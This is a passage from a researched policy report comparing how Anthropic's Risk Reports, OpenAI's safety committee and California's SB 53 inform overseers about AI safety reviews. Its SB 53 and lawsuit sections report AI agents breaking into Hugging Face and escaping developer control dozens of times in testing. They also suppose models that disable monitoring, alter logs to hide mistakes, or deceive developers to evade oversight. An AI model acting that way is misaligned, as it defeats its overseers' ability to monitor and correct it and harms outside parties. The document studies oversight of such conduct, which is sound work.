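The pilot also exposed a weakness in the rule about significant redactions. Only redacted evidence counts towards a compulsory review, but omitting evidence from a report can make a conclusion just as hard for readers to judge. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section. It had left much of the evidence out of the report, including internal test suites and data on whether AI was speeding up its research.

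### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document describing the company as of 15 July, on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's implications for cybersecurity, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off.

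The public also learned about Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company planned to use Model 2 only internally, and a system card normally accompanies a release, so outsiders might not have heard of it without the Risk Report. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new information that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

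Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz agreed with one of Claude's concerns, that developers who know which signs of misalignment they will measure may train a model to stop showing those signs. That is a sensible criticism to publish, but Claude's review is no substitute for an independent one.

METR again reviewed the section on automated research and published its findings on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

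This time METR had much more access, including to a private version of the report, though it could share less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. The public therefore knows that METR and Anthropic differed over the threshold, but can't see most of the evidence that would help settle who was right.

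### Whether late notice can discipline a decision

An obvious criticism of Anthropic's system is that a body can do little about a decision it hears about afterwards. In the earlier example, two of seven reviewers wanted another month to test a model's safeguards. Suppose the chief executive releases the model anyway. If the release falls just after a Risk Report, the board and the trust might wait nearly six months for the next report, unless a briefing comes first. If the trustees then asked for an external review, they might get an answer five weeks later. By then customers would have been using the model for about seven months, and it would be too late to do the extra testing before release.

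Anthropic's defenders can reply that the chief executive has to deal with the same trustees repeatedly. An executive who ignores a good objection in one report will have to defend that choice when the trustees read the next one. The trustees also elect directors who can replace the chief executive, and they can have outsiders check the company's reasoning, privately if necessary. An executive who expects this may fix a problem before anyone raises it. If that happens, outsiders will see no confrontation and may wrongly conclude that the trust is powerless.

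The reply is fairly convincing about the general quality of risk assessments but much less so about any single release. Electing new directors over one doubtful judgment would be drastic, and trustees would probably do it only in response to a pattern. The trustees also depend on the company for most of what they know. In February, an executive could have presented the survey of 16 employees in good faith, and trustees would have had little reason to question it.

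The trustees had not requested a review by August, which is also hard to interpret. METR was already reviewing the section on automated research, so the trustees may have seen no need to order another review. But METR had said in its spring review that it lacked expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and it had not assessed those sections. The trustees can request a review of a single section, and biological weapons would have been a good first choice after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. Mowshowitz thought the trust should request an external review next time at the latest.

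The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, may test the rule on compulsory review. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this disclosure on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models.

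Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model. The policy applies that label to a model that crosses the threshold, but it also lets the company treat the threshold as met based on a forecast. If Anthropic decides that no existing model qualifies, it can publish a heavily redacted report in February without being required to get an external review, though the trustees could still order one.

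## What do OpenAI's safety committee and the state attorneys general learn?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews models before release and can stop the company from releasing them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware learn much less. In October 2025, they made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. They also secured notice of governance changes, regular meetings and general information about the business, but none of the terms they announced requires OpenAI to tell them what a particular safety review concluded.

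### From the staff group to the committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, by appointing the company's directors. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group advises the executives, who make the decisions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them on behalf of the nonprofit's board.

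The committee was less independent at first. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees. Altman left the committee later that year. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), it had four members by November 2025, all directors of the nonprofit. The chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

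### The power to stop a release

OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily, and it wanted assurance that the two attorneys general would not object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. He set out his terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit dated 27 October.

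Under the memorandum, the company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The SSC can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

In the earlier example, a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and two of seven reviewers wanted another month to test the safeguards. OpenAI's framework would permit the release because the group as a whole judged the safeguards adequate. The SSC could side with the two dissenters and make the company wait, without showing that anyone had misapplied the framework. That freedom is valuable because developers set their own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did with its biological weapons threshold in May 2026.

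OpenAI also had to require the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers the decisions of SSC members. OpenAI's directors therefore may not count lost sales when weighing a month's delay over safety, although directors of an ordinary company would.

In practice the rule gives directors a lot of discretion. A director could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, which would be bad for humanity. That argument is about the mission, even though it also favours the stockholders.

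The boundaries of the approval right are also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that contains the approval right, or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The memorandum is clearest about releases. It also gives the committee oversight of model development, but doesn't specify whether the committee could stop a training run, or stop employees from using a model that OpenAI never intends to sell.

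### What reaches the committee

The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and board committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any other information they get about AI safety and security.

The chair should therefore know at least as much about safety as the company's directors. But if the executives never tell the company's board about a split in the Safety Advisory Group, this clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it either. The clause applies only to the chair, so another SSC member who isn't a company director would need some other way to see the same papers.

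OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but the memorandum doesn't name any safety report that the committee must receive first. Anthropic's trustees can't halt a release, although they do receive particular documents.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is little help here because it predates the restructuring. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it to reflect the committee's power to halt a release. The best evidence of how the committee works in practice comes from court proceedings.

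### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer a similar question as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's direction.

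Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model's release. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, called this encouraging but regretted the lack of detail about when and why the committee had acted.

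This is good evidence that the committee can affect a release, because Kolter was describing his own committee's actions in court. His reference to a "final review" also suggests that the committee looks at models before customers get them. But he had some interest in showing that the oversight works, since he sits on the nonprofit's board. The available testimony doesn't identify the two models, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

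The lack of pushback may mean that the executives respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. In either case, the testimony doesn't show what would happen if the committee demanded a long and expensive delay and the chief executive refused.

Kolter's account also suggests that questions caused more delays than formal requests did, which would mean the committee needs to know what to ask.

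### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations. The nonprofit had no chief executive in early September.

A clinical trial's monitoring committee at least has its own statistician. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC has anyone comparable.

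The committee may have plenty of help that outsiders can't see. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. These terms are generous on paper, but employees on loan from the company would be checking the work of their own colleagues and managers, and the committee would still have no staff of its own to tell it what the company had left out.

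At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The question was about research staff, so Taylor's answer doesn't establish that the SSC is neglected, but it is an odd way for the nonprofit's own chair to describe an organisation that can veto a release.

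The two boards also share most of their members. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, the heads of OpenAI's business customers Nubank and BNY, had joined both boards in July.

The mission-only rule is meant to address this conflict by having directors set aside, for safety decisions, the finances they otherwise oversee. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, some of it from the company's own compliance officer. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the rule works, because a director who votes against a delay can always give a mission-related reason.

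### The second independent director

OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined both that board and the SSC.

*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine directors served on both boards before and after he joined, while the nonprofit's board grew from ten members to 11. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not be on the company's board.

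The appointment may matter more for the committee than for the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

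A member with those views and a technical background is more likely to notice a weak argument in a safety review. But he is only one part-time director, and the public can't learn of his disagreements with the rest of the committee unless he or OpenAI discloses them.

### What California's attorney general receives

California's attorney general gets several things under the memorandum:

| What OpenAI must provide | When |
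|---|---|
| The contract containing the SSC's approval right, and any material amendments | Promptly |
| Notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | In advance |
| Notice of a change in who controls the company, its mission, the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or the location of either headquarters | At least 21 days before the nonprofit consents |
| Meetings with directors on the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
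| Meetings with senior members of the company | Quarterly, or more often if needed |
| Information about operations and progress towards the mission | "Timely" |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |

Most of this concerns who controls OpenAI. Bonta's office would hear in advance if the nonprofit planned to take away the SSC's power to halt a release, but no clause requires anyone to tell him if the SSC uses that power, or considers using it and decides not to. A drug regulator on the same terms would know the monitoring committee's rules and hear about any plan to change them, but would have no right to see the committee's recommendations.

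The attorney general's best chance of learning about a review comes from the promise of "timely" information. His staff set the meeting agenda together with OpenAI and could ask to discuss the review of a particular model. OpenAI could hardly argue that release decisions are unrelated to its operations. But the staff would first have to know there was something to ask about. In the biological weapons example, they would probably learn about the model from its public system card, on the same day as everyone else. The disagreement between reviewers might come up at the next quarterly meeting, but only if someone raised it.

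Other details make the channel less useful for safety. The directors who must be available twice a year come from the Mission & Strategy Committee, and the memorandum doesn't require the same of SSC members. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine transactions that require 21 days' notice, so he couldn't use that clause to pay a biologist to read a safety review. OpenAI and Bonta's office have not disclosed how often they meet or what they discuss.

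There is a reasonable case for this design. Bonta was supervising a charity's restructuring, and charity lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. Giving a committee the power to act on safety reports may do more good than sending them to an office that can't interpret them. If OpenAI breaks its commitments, the attorney general can take the dispute to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

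This approach depends on the committee being well informed and willing to use its power. The attorney general needs some way to check that it is, and the memorandum contains little that would help him do so. He would learn much more from a short notice after each final review, stating that the committee had met and whether it had asked for changes. Such a notice would reveal nothing that could help an attacker.

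### Delaware's version

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis. She announced a year later that she would not object.

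The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that closely match California's, including the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt a release and the chair's access to the company's board. Jennings also secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

The Not For Private Gain coalition compared the two agreements clause by clause. Delaware's formal statement also provides for annual public reports, regular meetings and 21 days' notice of major changes. The clearest difference is that only California's agreement requires OpenAI to give notice before moving a headquarters out of the state. Neither Delaware's announcement nor the coalition's comparison lists a duty to send Jennings the conclusions of safety reviews.

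### The missing annual report

The attorneys general and the public could have learned from the annual report how the first year had gone. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and does not appear to have done so by early December.

The coalition wanted the report to explain when the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model, what staff and funding it had, and how OpenAI had kept it informed of safety incidents. Those disclosures would be useful, but the memorandum requires only that the company demonstrate progress towards its mission. A report on medical research and charitable grants might satisfy that wording without mentioning the SSC.

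### From meetings to subpoenas

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation. He served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

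Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

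OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

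The lawsuit is about incidents, not review conclusions, and Bonta's account of OpenAI's cooperation is one side of a legal dispute. But the memorandum had entitled his office to quarterly meetings and timely information for almost a year, and the office still used a subpoena. The investigation produced a number that the public didn't have. If Bonta is right about OpenAI's cooperation, though, even the subpoena did not get him a full account of what had happened.

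Delaware's Department of Justice also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

### Boards at other developers

Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that gave most of the responsibility to managers. Google DeepMind assigned the review of its response plans to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Microsoft left deployment decisions to executive officers or their delegates, and referred more generally to oversight by its board. Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, and xAI planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. These companies revise their frameworks, so the current versions may include more detail about what their directors receive.

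## What must developers tell California under SB 53?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and, with each new model, a summary of their risk findings. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. Only these summaries regularly give a state agency a review's conclusion directly, and the law doesn't specify what OES should do with them.

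Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

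| What the developer provides | Which developers | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Public | Reviewed yearly, and republished within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report | All, with risk summaries from large ones | Public | By the day a new or substantially modified model comes out |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large | OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
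| Critical safety incident report | All | OES, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All | An appropriate authority | Within 24 hours |

### What the public can read

The framework explains how a company manages catastrophic risk and must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. The company must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework therefore shows outsiders how a safety review is supposed to work, but not what the review concluded about any particular model.

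Companies write their own frameworks, and the law sets no minimum safety standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The law itself imposes no such duty, but it does require large developers to comply with their frameworks, which was voluntary before SB 53. A large developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model therefore breaks the law if it releases one anyway.

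The company can still change the promise, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker threshold after the company has started using it.

The transparency report comes closer to disclosing what a review concluded. Every frontier developer must list basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law doesn't require the company to explain why it decided to release the model or whether any reviewer disagreed.

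A company must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly for development or testing doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing anything about that model under this rule.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. That preserves evidence for a later investigation, although the law doesn't expressly give any state office the right to inspect it routinely. A company also doesn't have to describe evidence that it never put in the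 document, or justify leaving it out, which is the same gap METR found in Anthropic's policy on redactions.

### What OES receives about models used in-house

Large developers must send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. A model used only inside the company can still be dangerous. For example, employees may give it access to the company's code and computers, and it may learn to get around the systems that monitor it.

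The law doesn't define "internal use". A legal commentary, Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), suggested the phrase might refer to updates or modifications to a model. It more naturally reads as use by the company itself. The framework rules support this reading, because they list a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" as one of the risks of internal use.

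The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The public transparency report must include the results of each assessment as well as a summary, but the confidential version need only include the summary. A summary would be of little use without the results, but it could still be very short. A company doesn't have to tell OES whether it went ahead with the model or whether anyone objected.

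The information can also be old when it arrives. A developer that finishes an assessment on 2 January and reports at the end of each quarter would send the summary on 31 March, 88 days later. By comparison, the sponsor of a drug trial has 15 days to report a finding after determining that it qualifies. An AI developer can propose a schedule other than quarterly to OES in writing, provided the schedule is "reasonable". The law doesn't define "reasonable" either.

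OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It must review developers' incident reports but has no express duty to review the summaries. The law lets OES and the attorney general forward incident reports and whistleblower complaints to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. If a company wrote in a summary that its newest model had repeatedly tried to evade monitoring, OES could meet its express duties by storing the summary securely, and nothing in SB 53 would allow it to halt the model's use.

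The public can't request the summaries, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, along with incident reports and employees' complaints. The Legislature's stated reason was that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the documents, but it doesn't prevent OES from publishing how many summaries it has received and from which companies.

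### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people", or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also do at least one of the following:

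- give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon
- engage in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape control, which the law describes as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

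The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, if someone dies or is physically hurt as a result.
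2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", as defined above.
3. A developer's "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

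The first three require actual harm, but the fourth, deception, doesn't. It is the only kind of incident that a company might have to report because of what its own staff noticed, before anyone was hurt. Summaries of the law tend to leave it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described reportable incidents as only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) made a similar omission.

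It is still hard for an incident to fall into this category. Suppose an employee discovers that a coding model altered a log to hide a mistake. The company would have to decide whether the model was deceiving its developer, whether it did so to subvert monitoring, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the company answered no to any of these questions, it would have nothing to report, and OES would probably never learn that it had considered them.

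An incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a police force instead of the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which might not hear about the risk for another two weeks.

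Members of the public can report incidents too, and OES may review what they send. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, pointed out that the report will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

In the earlier biological weapons example, nobody has misused the model. If the company releases it, Californians can read a summary of the finding on the day of release, probably without the two reviewers' dissent. OES gets no incident report, and it gets an internal-use summary only if the company has separately assessed the risks of using the model in-house. If the company keeps the model for its own staff and assesses those risks, OES should get a summary within about three months, but the public gets nothing.

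### The September 2025 amendments

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's narrower SB 53 was meant to put those recommendations into practice.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved Wiener's SB 53 in July, but the bill then changed so much on the Assembly floor that it had to return to the committee on 11 September. The chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

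The analysis lists these changes among others:

| | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for in-house models | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Dropped |

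The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm. Incident reports would originally have gone to the attorney general, according to a comparison of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditors would also have had to send the attorney general a summary of their findings within 30 days of finishing an audit. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

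There is a reasonable case for keeping the internal-use assessments confidential. An account of how an unreleased model evades its safeguards could help someone steal or misuse it, and a company may write more frankly if its competitors can't read the result. But frankness helps only if someone competent reads the document and can respond. The Legislature's amendments removed public access to these assessments, along with the auditors who would have checked whether companies followed their own rules. The assessments instead go to an agency that has no express duty to review them.

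### Whether the law rewards making fewer assessments

SB 53 requires developers to send OES a summary of "any assessment", so a company must summarise every assessment it makes. But the clause doesn't itself require any assessments, and a company that makes none has nothing to send.

The framework rules partly solve this. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. It must then do what it described. If its framework says staff will assess every new model before more than 100 employees can use it, skipping the assessment is a violation.

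But each company chooses how specific its framework is. Suppose a second developer's framework says only that it assesses internal models "as appropriate", and both companies use similar models for research for six months. The first makes two assessments, finds in one that its model sometimes disables monitoring, and sends OES both summaries, while the second makes no assessments and sends nothing. The second company would then look safer in OES's files.

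The attorney general could respond that such a vague framework doesn't describe the company's approach and so breaks the law. That argument might succeed against an almost empty framework, but it would be harder to win against one with several pages on internal use that never committed the company to a particular test, model or date. The company also decides which work to call an assessment, so its engineers could discuss a worrying result at length without producing anything its lawyers thought they had to summarise.

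For now, developers probably have little incentive to avoid assessments. A confidential summary poses little risk to a company, since OES can't use it to stop a model, and developers have their own reasons to find out whether a model might sabotage their work. Anthropic already voluntarily publishes assessments of some in-house models. If the legislature gave OES the power to act on the summaries without also requiring assessments, developers would have more reason to avoid looking for problems.

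One remedy would be to require developers to reply every quarter, even when they have nothing to summarise. Each developer would list the frontier models its staff had used, state which it had assessed, and explain why it had not assessed the others. OES could then tell whether a company had found no problems or had not assessed its models.

### False statements and penalties

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should cover the summaries that go to OES, since it isn't limited to published documents. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

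Both conditions have to hold, so an executive who sincerely believed an absurd claim would not qualify. Most review conclusions are contested judgments, which usually would qualify. A company would also have a good defence if it made an error like the miscount in Anthropic's February staff survey honestly and despite taking reasonable care.

The exception may also favour companies that know less. If an assessment has found a serious danger, executives can't claim in good faith that they know of none. Executives who never commissioned an assessment might be able to make that claim, unless a court decided that it was unreasonable to reassure the public without checking.

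Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a banned statement, or breaking its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. That does little to deter a company that expects to gain far more from releasing a model early, although penalties for several violations could add up and a public lawsuit could also harm the company. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, even though they also have to report incidents.

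The attorney general would need technical help to bring most of these cases. Hirst and Hossain wrote in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Employees who disagree with a review

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a review that the company would prefer to keep private. The developer can't punish the employee for doing so or use a contract to prevent it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

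An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and a successful employee can recover legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. Employees who use it must receive monthly updates, and the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a complaint accuses a particular officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The board can therefore learn about a disputed review that it might otherwise not hear about, but only if an employee complains.

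A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The dissenting reviewers in the biological weapons example would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not. An earlier draft protected employees generally. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing eligibility.

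"Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a legal violation. That law helps less when the company is doing something dangerous but legal. SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, so an engineer outside the safety team could correctly identify a danger but have no violation to report.

Even the two reviewers would have to consider whether their case was strong enough. A reviewer can want another month of testing without having reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. The law protects an employee who reports such a danger, but it gives the state no routine way to learn that reviewers disagreed.

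### The first year

In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, OES describes the secure portal it has set up for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of OES that shares information about threats and coordinates the response to cyberattacks. OES doesn't appear to have published how many reports or summaries it has received.

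That makes OES a sensible place to report an attack in progress. Judging a company's argument that its in-house model is safe is a different job, closer to METR's review of Anthropic's reports. In August 2026 Newsom announced an AI cyber defence group within the centre. At a hearing the same day, OpenAI's witness said the group's purpose was to prepare for AI-enabled threats and help defenders protect public agencies, infrastructure, businesses and consumers (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

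At the same hearing, an OES official said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Her remark shows that seven months after the law took effect, the head of a committee that had helped write it couldn't say whether the confidential channel was working. OES could have settled part of that question by listing the companies that had sent summaries. She was not accusing any particular company, and an absence of incident reports would not show that one had broken the law.

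No developer appears to have been penalized under SB 53 by early December. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, seeking civil penalties, but a court would need time to decide the case.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a long guide to implementing the law on 10 November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and argues that California should strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

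Several contributors to the guide have ties to organisations it concerns. Since working on it, Michael Chen, one of its 13 authors, has joined OES; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another author, has joined Anthropic; and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar also helped lead the 2025 expert report that first proposed "trust but verify", so he was partly assessing an approach he had helped devise. These ties are a reason for some caution about the guide's favourable view of the law, though they also mean that people with relevant knowledge wrote it.

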